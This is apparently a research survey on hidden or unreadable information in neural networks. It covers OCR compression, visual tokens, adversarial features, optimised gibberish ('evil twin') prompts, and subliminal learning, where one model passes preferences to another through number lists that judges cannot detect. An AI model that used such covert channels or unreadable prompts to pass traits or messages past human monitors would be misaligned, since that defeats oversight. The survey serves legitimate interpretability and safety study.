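| Random letters throughout | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

DeepSeek-OCR's errors show that it guesses words. It wrote "already" where the page had "ayreadl", and "Square" where it had "Squeaker". With 256 visual tokens, absurd sentences barely reduced its accuracy, so guessing matters most when the model has fewer tokens.

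Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from guessing the text rather than reading the image. But the random pages are not a clean test of that, because they also contain much more information to store. A random letter in mixed case takes log₂(52) ≈ 5.7 bits to specify, while a letter of predictable English takes far fewer. Some capitals, such as "V", also differ from their lowercase forms only in size, which a shrunken picture hardly preserves. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional text recognition program, still read 89.5% of the random text, so the letters were legible in the original pictures, but it doesn't have to pass a whole page through 64 vectors.

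Zhuang and colleagues looked for the point where the vectors can hold no more text by putting increasing amounts of text into pictures of a fixed size. DeepSeek-OCR made almost no errors on the shortest texts. On longer texts its results became erratic, and it read some pages almost perfectly but made many mistakes on others of the same length. Beyond a certain length it failed on practically every page. The erratic range ended at about 2.2 times the length at which it began, whatever the resolution.

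In the erratic range, the team shifted each badly read picture a few pixels in various directions and kept the best result, which eliminated nearly all the errors. A shift changes which letters the patch boundaries cut through, much as changing one letter can alter how a tokenizer splits a word. Beyond the point of failure, no shift helped, which suggests that the vectors could not hold that much text.

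The team also shuffled blocks of text to prevent the model from relying on its knowledge of language. But each block was about a quarter of a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, or a passage of similar length from another book, so nearly every sentence stayed intact and the model could still guess words from context. The limit they found therefore applies to English prose and is probably lower for arbitrary strings.

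DeepSeek's successor model, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026), uses a language model as part of its vision encoder. In general-purpose models, storing text as images shortens the input much less. Ge (2026), in *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, asked five models questions about long documents, given either as text or as images. For the four models without special training in reading compressed pages, the settings that kept accuracy within a few points reduced the input by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.

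Those models could read the pages almost perfectly. Qwen3.8-27B transcribed 98.7% of the words, and Kimi-K3 99.8%. But Qwen answered 92.7% of the questions correctly with text and only 88.2% with pictures, and with pictures it wrote more than twice as many tokens before finishing its answer. Transcription errors explain little of this, because Qwen could transcribe the relevant sentences about as often for the questions it got wrong with pictures as for those it got right. When Ge gave Kimi-K3 its own transcription as text, its accuracy and the length of its reasoning returned to normal. So the vectors held the words in a form that the models could transcribe but used less well to answer questions.

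### Visual tokens with a fixed vocabulary

Some models represent pictures using only tokens from a fixed list. An image tokenizer learns a set of vectors (8,192 in Chameleon) and replaces each patch of a picture with the nearest vector. The picture becomes a series of numbered symbols, which people can analyse with the tools they use for language.

Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, compared the output of five image tokenizers with 36 human languages. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern called Zipf's law. Single visual tokens did not follow this law in the paper's data, although its abstract says visual tokens do. The tokenizers used single tokens too evenly, and the fit improved only for runs of three or more. Almost the entire visual vocabulary had appeared after the first 100 pictures, whereas new words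 kept appearing in the human languages. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites other work that found word-like frequencies in visual tokens, so the question is not settled.

Because visual tokens are used evenly, they can't be compressed much. Chan and colleagues applied Huffman coding, which gives short codes to frequent symbols and long codes to rare ones. It reduced the size of text by about 35%, from an average of 13.8 bits per token to 9.0, and the size of visual tokens by 2.9%, from an average of 11.0 bits to 10.7.

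The researchers also trained a program to find grammatical rules in the sequences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each step, was about 25 for English and German captions and between 595 and 739 for visual tokens. The comparison puts images at a disadvantage because they read the patches row by row, which separates each patch from the one directly below it.

Individual visual tokens don't seem to be names for things either. They best matched parts of objects, such as a wing or a wheel, but predictions of the part from the token were right only 4 to 7% of the time. Parts rank lowest on another of the paper's measures.

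These results make "language" a poor description of visual tokens, but they provide little evidence about hidden information, because an efficient encoding of any content, including plain English, would also use its symbols evenly and resist further compression.

### Unreadable storage and unfamiliar content

People cannot read a page of text by looking at 100 lists of numbers, just as they cannot see a photograph by looking at the bytes of an image file. In both cases, a decoder recovers something people understand. The regularities that let DeepSeek-OCR recover a page are mostly the shapes of letters and the patterns of English, which people also use to read bad handwriting. Because these regularities are familiar to people, compact storage alone gives the hidden-feature claim very little support.

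Likewise, when a nearest-word method such as LatentLens matches a visual token with a suitable word, the token's content is at least partly familiar. Any hidden features would have to be in the 32% of visual tokens that LatentLens can't match with a suitable word, or in whatever the matched words leave unexplained about the rest. There is no evidence yet of information there of a kind people don't use, though few researchers have looked for it. The effect of patch boundaries is a regularity that people don't use, but in the experiments it only made the text harder to recover.

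DeepSeek-OCR comes closer to the code claim than anything in the image generators. Its vectors depend on the page, and the text it writes depends on the vectors, so it meets the conditions that Lowe and colleagues call positive signaling and positive listening. However, developers built the channel, chose the message and rewarded its recovery. The result shows that networks can learn to pass text through vectors that people cannot read, but not that a language model does this unprompted in the tokens it writes. Written tokens can also carry much less information than these vectors, with a maximum of 17 bits for one token from DeepSeek's vocabulary.

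Krojer and colleagues suggest comparing how interpretable and uninterpretable visual tokens affect a model's performance as a next step. An experimenter could go further and remove from each visual token everything that its English descriptions account for. If the model still answered some questions correctly, and people given the same pictures could not say what it was relying on, what was left of the tokens would be a good place to look for a hidden feature.

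## Unreadable prompts found by computer search

The clearest evidence that networks can use patterns people do not notice comes from image classifiers. Adversarial examples are pictures with changes too slight for a person to see but large enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these errors arise because classifiers respond to faint pixel patterns that also help them recognise ordinary pictures. Researchers had previously tended to treat such errors as aberrations.

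In their definition, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 for one and −1 for the other, and that f averages zero over all pictures. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

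E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Ordinary training favors features that help predict the class, whether or not they are robust. It therefore doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

### Dogs labelled as cats

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such textures exist by slightly changing the pixels of a picture, for example of a dog, until an existing classifier classified it as a cat, and then labelling it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The training pictures looked mislabelled to people.

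| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row, the fixed version, is the most convincing. Every dog was relabeled as a cat, so a classifier that learned from the visible animals would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. The random version is weaker evidence because visible features can correlate with the new labels and account for a small part of the accuracy.

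The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures, the original adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that learned most from those pictures. However, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that do not transfer to other classifiers and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a rival cause, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

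There is good evidence that something like the hidden-feature claim holds for pictures. Text is a harder case because a reader can see every token that has been replaced. It is still unclear whether the resulting gibberish affects a model for reasons the reader could work out.

### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as readable ones, and called them "evil twins". They first had a model write 100 outputs, d₁ to d₁₀₀, in response to a readable prompt p*. They then looked for another prompt p that makes the following average as small as possible:

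(1/100) Σ [ ln P(dᵢ | p*) − ln P(dᵢ | p) ]

This estimates the KL divergence between the outputs of the two prompts. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only has to find a prompt that makes the 100 outputs as probable as possible. It repeatedly replaces one token at a time and keeps the replacements that make the outputs more probable.

The search produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" for the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", with a divergence of 3.7. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 outputs and asked it for a prompt that could have led to them. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which has a divergence of 19.4, so the gibberish matched the original much better than this sensible question did.

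A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical output is about e^3.7 ≈ 40 times less probable with the twin than with the original prompt. If the answer is 100 tokens long, the probability drops by less than 4% per token on average. With a divergence of 19.4, it would drop by about 18%.

Parts of the twin are readable. It contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's question leaves out the number, so nothing in it tells the model to stop after two methods. The search found a prompt that gives the number in Hungarian, much as Millière built words for birds from pieces of several languages.

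Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 twins found with the model Vicuna-7B to other models, and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of the twins, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Of the 14 models, only Haiku got it for fewer than 50. The twins therefore do not depend on a peculiarity of Vicuna's weights.

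However, the search for these 100 twins started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, so the twins could still contain words from them. In 92% of cases, a twin that started from a GPT-4 suggestion ended up closer to the original prompt than the suggestion was. For twins that started from arbitrary tokens, the figure was 54%. The transfer test also had no control, such as the original words in random order, to show how well the models would have answered from a few keywords.

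### Why the search ends in gibberish

A search that ignores readability will usually end in gibberish because far more strings are gibberish than readable. Vicuna's tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens. If a writer of English had 50 sensible choices at each position, about 10¹⁷ of those strings would be readable. Even if a readable string were 10²⁴ times as likely to work as a random one, working gibberish strings would outnumber working readable ones by ten thousand to one.

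Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, make this argument formally. For an answer a and a prompt q,

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q)

where P(q) is the probability of the prompt as a piece of text. The usual search maximises P(a | q) and drops P(q). They put P(q) back and drew samples from the product, starting from questions that a model had written backwards from the answers. On 371 question-answer pairs, their prompts were more fluent than those of the other methods, and made the answer only modestly less probable than the real questions did. The usual search often made the answer far more probable than the real question did, at the price of almost no fluency.

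The strangest tokens seem unnecessary for a good match. Melamed and colleagues repeated their search without about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in a collection of English text, and the twins matched the original prompts about as well as before. Penalising improbable prompts made the twins more readable, but they reproduced the original prompts' effects less closely.

### Facts and sums in garbled form

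Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, applied the idea to whole passages and tested whether models could answer questions about them. Their search looks for a string x from which models can reconstruct a natural sentence S, by maximising the sum of

log P(S | x, task)

over two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and over several wordings of the reconstruction task. It starts with the words of S in shuffled order, with exclamation marks inserted at random, and then substitutes tokens one at a time.

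In one original sentence, Carly collected seven starfish with five arms each and a seastar with 14 arms. The optimised version begins "Each and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7" and continues with scraps of code and German. It still contains "Carly", "collected", "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14.

The first test used 100 short statements about invented people and companies, so the models could not answer from memory. The second used 100 simple maths problems. In both, the questions were in plain English and only the background text was garbled. The table gives the accuracy of five models that were not used in the search. "Shuffled" is the search's starting point.

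| Model | Facts: natural | Facts: optimised | Facts: shuffled | Maths: natural | Maths: optimised | Maths: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
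| Average | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The shuffled words alone were enough to answer more than half of the factual questions, unsurprisingly, since a correct answer only has to contain the right keyword. The search closed 59% of the gap between shuffled and natural text on the factual questions and 44% on the maths. It therefore added something that the shuffled words lack, and five other models could use it.

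Models that had not been trained to chat could also use the garbled text. Given eight worked examples in plain English, the base version of Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the garbled maths problems, compared with 87% of the natural ones. The ability to read such strings therefore does not come from training on users' noisy requests.

Duan and colleagues also compared their optimised strings with natural text from which they had removed the less important tokens. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the maths problems from the shortened text when 70% of the tokens remained, compared with 75% from the optimised strings. But this comparison is unfair, because in the example they print, the shortened text has lost the number 14, so no reader could work out the total number of arms.

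### Training on garbled instructions

The same team asked whether a model can learn from such text. They took a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and searched for a garbled version of each one. The answers stayed in plain English. They then trained three base models on the garbled set and, for comparison, on versions with natural instructions, with random tokens in place of the instructions, and with no instructions. The table gives the average score on a broad collection of test questions.

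| Instructions in the training set | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Optimised | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

For Llama-3-8B, the similar results from natural and garbled instructions are weak evidence that the garbled text carries information, because training with no instructions was only four points worse. On the multiple-choice questions, training with empty and random instructions gave higher scores than training with natural ones (0.579 and 0.563 against 0.545). A base model can apparently learn much of how to respond helpfully from the answers alone.

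The result is stronger for Llama-3-70B, where the controls scored about 13 points below natural instructions and the garbled instructions closed nearly all of that gap. In direct comparisons of responses, the three models trained on garbled instructions beat their counterparts trained on natural ones in 47% to 52% of cases. The garbled instructions must have carried much of the content of the originals. But the training tests had no version with shuffled words, so they cannot show whether the models learned from anything beyond keywords.

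In a further experiment, the team trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on garbled maths problems and tested them on other garbled problems. Their average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on natural problems and 14.5% after training with the problems left out. So the strings share regularities that a model can learn. The models may have learned which kinds of token to ignore, such as scraps of code. The team did not test this by training on other kinds of noise around the same keywords.

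### The words left in the strings

Duan and colleagues describe their strings as incomprehensible to people but meaningful to models, but their own analysis supports a more modest reading. When they removed one token at a time, the model's last internal vector usually changed a lot if the token also occurred in the natural sentence and only a little if it didn't.

The models also seem to use the question to put the keywords back in order. As a model processed the plain English question after the garbled text, its internal vectors moved closer to those for the natural text, and the largest shift came at the words that named what the question was about. This is plausible because a question about the number of arms, for example, indicates which of the scattered words belong together. In one example about a man selling geckos, the keywords were in the order "twice geckos year before last sold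 Brandon He", but the words decoded from the middle of the network began "brandon He sold". The evidence for reordering is only a few such examples, so it is suggestive at best.

The strings worked much worse when the team started the search without the original tokens and barred it from using them. The team mentions this only briefly, as a limitation, but it is the most telling result, because a search that had found a private vocabulary should not have needed the English words.

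Part of the gain over shuffled words may come from synonyms. In one natural sentence, the invented company EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative. The optimised version has "launched" and "initiative", but also "nouvelles", French for "new", and "packstoff", German for packaging material. A person who knew both languages could use these clues. The search also had many chances to place related words closer together than a random shuffle does.

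Keywords help less as a task gets harder. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shuffled the words in tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Open-weight models kept 32–52% of their advantage over guessing on an easier test, but at most 27% on any round of a harder one. Duan and colleagues similarly found that keywords helped more with facts, where a model can often copy the answer, than with maths, where it has to know which number belongs to what.

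The paper's title echoes that of Ilyas and colleagues, but its garbled sentences contain readable words that point to the right answer. In Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled pictures, everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, so only invisible patterns could explain the classifier's success. None of these studies produced a closer equivalent, such as a string whose readable words describe a company's packaging but which models reliably interpret as saying that Carly has a starfish.

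### Different routes through the network

Evidence from inside the models fits the keyword explanation less well. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied how two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, completed facts such as which continent a place is in. For that task, inserting the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name worked better than inserting "belongs to the continent of". Across all the tasks, OPT-350m was 43.4% accurate with optimised prompts and 29.5% accurate with prompts written by people. However, the search used up to 1,000 example facts for each task, and nobody had tuned the human prompts this way.

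Kervadec and colleagues then compared which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 between human prompts and those found by search. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words such as "why" and "really". In the smaller model, units typical of prompts found by search responded mostly to programming terms, numbers and punctuation. They concluded that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

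Such a pathway would be a good candidate for a hidden feature if it retrieved facts independently of the words in the prompt, but unusual units are weak evidence of this because an unusual string should activate them whatever the model does with it. Only four units in each model were typical of optimised prompts made of real tokens, so the description of these units also rests on very few examples. In the larger model, those four responded to many more ordinary words, and the overlap with human prompts was higher. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how the units help produce the right answer. They did show that training matters, because the same search on untrained copies of the network found prompts that scored 0% in nearly all cases.

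Two years later, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested whether the unusual activity matters in a larger study, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They made evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. Simple classifiers using a small number of internal activations could tell the twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. The same method did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The paper does not explain this result, which is puzzling if the classifiers merely detect strange strings.

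The researchers then set the distinguishing activations to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. If the model processed the twins through a separate mechanism, this should have changed its predictions for the twins and largely preserved those for natural prompts. In most layers, it changed both about equally, and more than zeroing random activations did. The features that distinguish the two kinds of prompt therefore seem necessary for processing both.

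In the models trained to follow instructions, the predictions that the researchers read off for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged sharply in the last few. A network could therefore use the same clues in the same way for both prompts even though its activity in the middle layers differs. The difference could also come from a hidden feature that these tools cannot isolate, so the result weakens Kervadec and colleagues' interpretation without refuting it.

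Melamed, McCabe and Huang also trained a small model on children's stories, with a tokenizer that treats each word as one token. This rules out accidental word fragments and makes the twins easier to read. For a sentence about Bob proudly showing a picture he had just printed, the twin contained "display", "colours", "page", "beamed" and "show". The other words, including "pear" and "mitten", looked irrelevant. The most influential token was the exclamation mark at the end.

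### Fillers and the last token

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that make a model write an exact continuation. Their main results concern 208 such prompts for the model Pythia-6.9B, and five other models gave similar results. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. The search has to fill ten positions, so some of the gibberish is probably just filler.

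They could almost never delete or replace the last token. It usually leads naturally into the model's output. For example, one prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends with "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." This is expected when the search is for a prompt that produces one particular sentence, because ending on a word that commonly comes before that sentence makes it more likely.

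The team then replaced the remaining tokens one at a time with each of the 10,000 most common ones. Some of the original tokens were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace. Others had few substitutes, and these were usually related in meaning, as "Irish" is to "Ireland". When the researchers changed "Phoenix" to "Toronto" in one otherwise meaningless prompt, the largest city in Arizona became the largest city in Canada in the model's output, so at least that part of the prompt had the effect a person would expect.

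The four researchers also marked which tokens seemed important to them. The marked tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. The researchers could see the continuation while marking them, so the result shows that people can make sense of such prompts afterwards, but not that they could predict what a prompt will do.

The original evil-twins experiments seem to contradict the idea of fillers. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens with a marker for an unknown word, and this changed the output of the twins more than that of natural prompts. Few replacements left the output unchanged. The results probably conflict because the tests differ. An unknown-word marker is a strange input that may disturb the model, whereas choosing from 10,000 common tokens gives many chances of finding a harmless substitute for each filler. KL divergence also registers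 shifts in probability that are too small to change the text the model writes.

The order of the tokens before the last one also matters. When Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues kept the last token in place and shuffled the others, the model almost always produced a different output. They suggest that shuffling breaks up words made of several tokens, and found that neighbouring tokens were in their more common order in about 60% of the pairs they could check.

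Natural prompts behaved in much the same way. The researchers could remove an average of 61% of the tokens from ordinary Wikipedia text without changing the continuation, and what remained often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) improves prompts by deleting tokens from worked examples until they are no longer grammatical, and its results match those of earlier methods. Some of the properties that seem specific to gibberish therefore come from how language models use text in general.

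### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

A clearly written prompt can also have an effect that its meaning does not explain. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona that did not mention the task, and kept those that improved another model's answers. On school maths problems not used in the search, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92.0% with the best of these instructions, compared with 83.1% when asked to reason step by step. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B showed no gain, scoring 53.2% against 53.7%.

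This is closer to a hidden feature than most of the gibberish, because nothing in the readable content suggests why the prompt should help with arithmetic. There may still be an ordinary explanation. With the seven standard prompts, the larger model scored from 47% to 83% on the same problems, so its score depended heavily on how it set out its answers. An instruction to follow some ceremonial format could help by making the model finish its calculation or state the result clearly. Batorski and colleagues found that the effects were specific to a model and a set of questions, so a quirk of one network is a likelier explanation than a regularity shared by many.

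In all these experiments, a search procedure chose the strings and the tested models only responded to them, so the experiments provide no evidence for the code claim.

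## Number lists that pass on a model's preferences

Search programs chose the garbled prompts, but in subliminal learning a language model writes the unreadable material. In a 2025 study, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

### From owls to numbers and back

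The two models, the "teacher" and the "student", start as copies of the same network. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it thousands of times to continue a short list of numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the list is 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher continues it with 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436.

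A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favourite animal, wording the question 50 different ways.

According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a student model based on GPT-4.1 chose owls more than 60% of the time. Students trained on lists from a neutral teacher chose owls 12% of the time, so training on number lists alone does not explain the preference.

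Cloud and colleagues also looked for signs of the owl preference in the number lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that other language models, acting as judges, could not identify the trait, and neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shuffling the numbers across all the replies, which keeps every number but destroys the order, sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

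The preference also failed to pass between unrelated models. For example, lists from GPT-4.1 did not transfer it to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, *Beyond Owls*, 2026).

### One step of training

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why the starting point matters. A toy model with invented figures illustrates it. Suppose a network has one adjustable weight, w, which starts at 0. Its score for "owl" is 2w, and its score for the number 087 is 0.1w. Raising w to 1 produces a teacher with scores of 2 and 0.1. If a student also starts at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's score for 087, it has to raise w to 1 too, which raises its score for "owl" to 2.

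A student from another family might have a score of −0.1w for 087. To match the same teacher, it has to lower w to −1, which lowers its score for "owl" to −2, even though it learned the number as well as the first student did.

Real networks have billions of weights, but a similar argument holds for one small step. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's weights, with ε small. The matrix J records how the outputs on a number prompt change with each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

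δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

and the part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is

Δ · δ = ηε ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training prompts are about. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to owls, and the guarantee no longer holds.

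A student model may move towards its teacher without acquiring the teacher's preference. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, point out that the part of the step in the teacher's direction should raise the preference, because movement in that direction created it. The rest of the step could work against it. The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. A system prompt doesn't change them, so the argument fits Cloud and colleagues' trained teachers better than their prompted ones.

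### Tokens that rise and fall together

The gradient argument says nothing about which numbers carry the preference. Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that some tokens are "entangled". A language model scores each possible next token i by multiplying its final internal vector h with a vector uᵢ for that token:

score of token i = uᵢ · h

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the hidden vector h has only a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other. Adding a small multiple a of the "owl" vector to h therefore changes the score of the token "087" by a(u_owl · u_087). When that product is positive, a teacher model that prefers owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student model that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

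Zur and colleagues found entangled numbers by telling Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asking for its favourite, and noting which number had the highest probability. When the system prompt instead said that the model loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded and failed on some of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others.

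In the last test, Zur and colleagues prevented the teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, which should stop the transfer if rare tokens carry the preference. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that such tokens contribute to the effect but do not fully explain it.

### Where the teachers disagree

Simon Schrodi and colleagues located the signal differently, at the few positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would usually continue a list in the same way, but after "654, 8", one might write a 2 and the other a 7. Schrodi and colleagues call these divergence tokens.

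Schrodi and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the preference still passed when the students trained only on tokens that were not entangled. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transfer mostly disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens from training. Entangled tokens, at least as Zur and colleagues identified them, are therefore not necessary for the transfer.

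A preference can also pass without the teacher choosing unlikely tokens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied how randomly the teacher picked its numbers. The preference for cats passed most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, although more randomness helped for eagles.

However, the frequency of individual numbers matters more in some models than the shuffling test suggested. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then filled new lists by drawing numbers independently at those frequencies, so the order of the numbers carried no information. These lists produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three versions of the small model Pythia-160M, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models.

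The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Divergence tokens mark where in a list the evidence about the teacher lies, but they don't explain why a teacher that prefers owls would write a 2 there. A link between "owl" and certain numbers is one possible reason. The experiments rule out only the claim that a short list of numbers tied to each animal explains the whole effect.

### What the student picks up

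Blank and colleagues tried to explain how the signal changes the student. They averaged the changes that the system prompt makes to the teacher's internal vectors to get one direction, called a steering vector. Training on the numbers shifted the student's vectors in much the same direction. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Resetting it in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best tended to be those whose steering vectors changed the original model's answers most.

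Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with this. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of teachers biased by a steering vector learned that vector, but students of prompted teachers acquired the preference while hardly learning the vector used for comparison. Part of the disagreement may come from that comparison vector, which they took from requests to talk about an animal rather than from the system prompt. But they also trained a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably transfer the preference.

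Hadley and Gultepe then asked whether the links between animals and numbers are meaningful or accidents of the network. A model that prefers cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, a link that a person could work out. The researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the links were meaningful, noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This favours the accidental explanation, though they tried only one version of the test and acknowledge that noise need not be the main cause of transfer in an unaltered model.

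*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines whether students also acquire related traits, such as a liking for Kyoto from a teacher that prefers Tokyo, and compares the pattern across models. Such transfer is compatible with accidental links between numbers and preferences, because once training has moved a student towards Tokyo, its ordinary knowledge of Japan may lead it to like Kyoto too.

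Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher can also pass on skills to a student. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it respond to unrelated everyday instructions. A student trained on the responses improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. Restricting the training of both models to their attention layers raised the student's score to 59.8%.

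A harder skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network. The student learned part of this skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. When it trained on the written tokens alone, its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct answers. The probabilities contain much more information than the text, so this result is only weak evidence about what token patterns can carry.

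### Replications and other models

The effect is real but sensitive to the details of training. Many of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions in that correction. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artifact of LoRA.

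Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists didn't have the same effect as adding new ones, which fits a weak signal that emerges only over many examples.

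Nief and colleagues also found that a student expressed its teacher's preference less often without the system prompt used in training. They trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt. At rank 32, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

Preferences can transfer between different models, though usually weakly. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models and counted how often one gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

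| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
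| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

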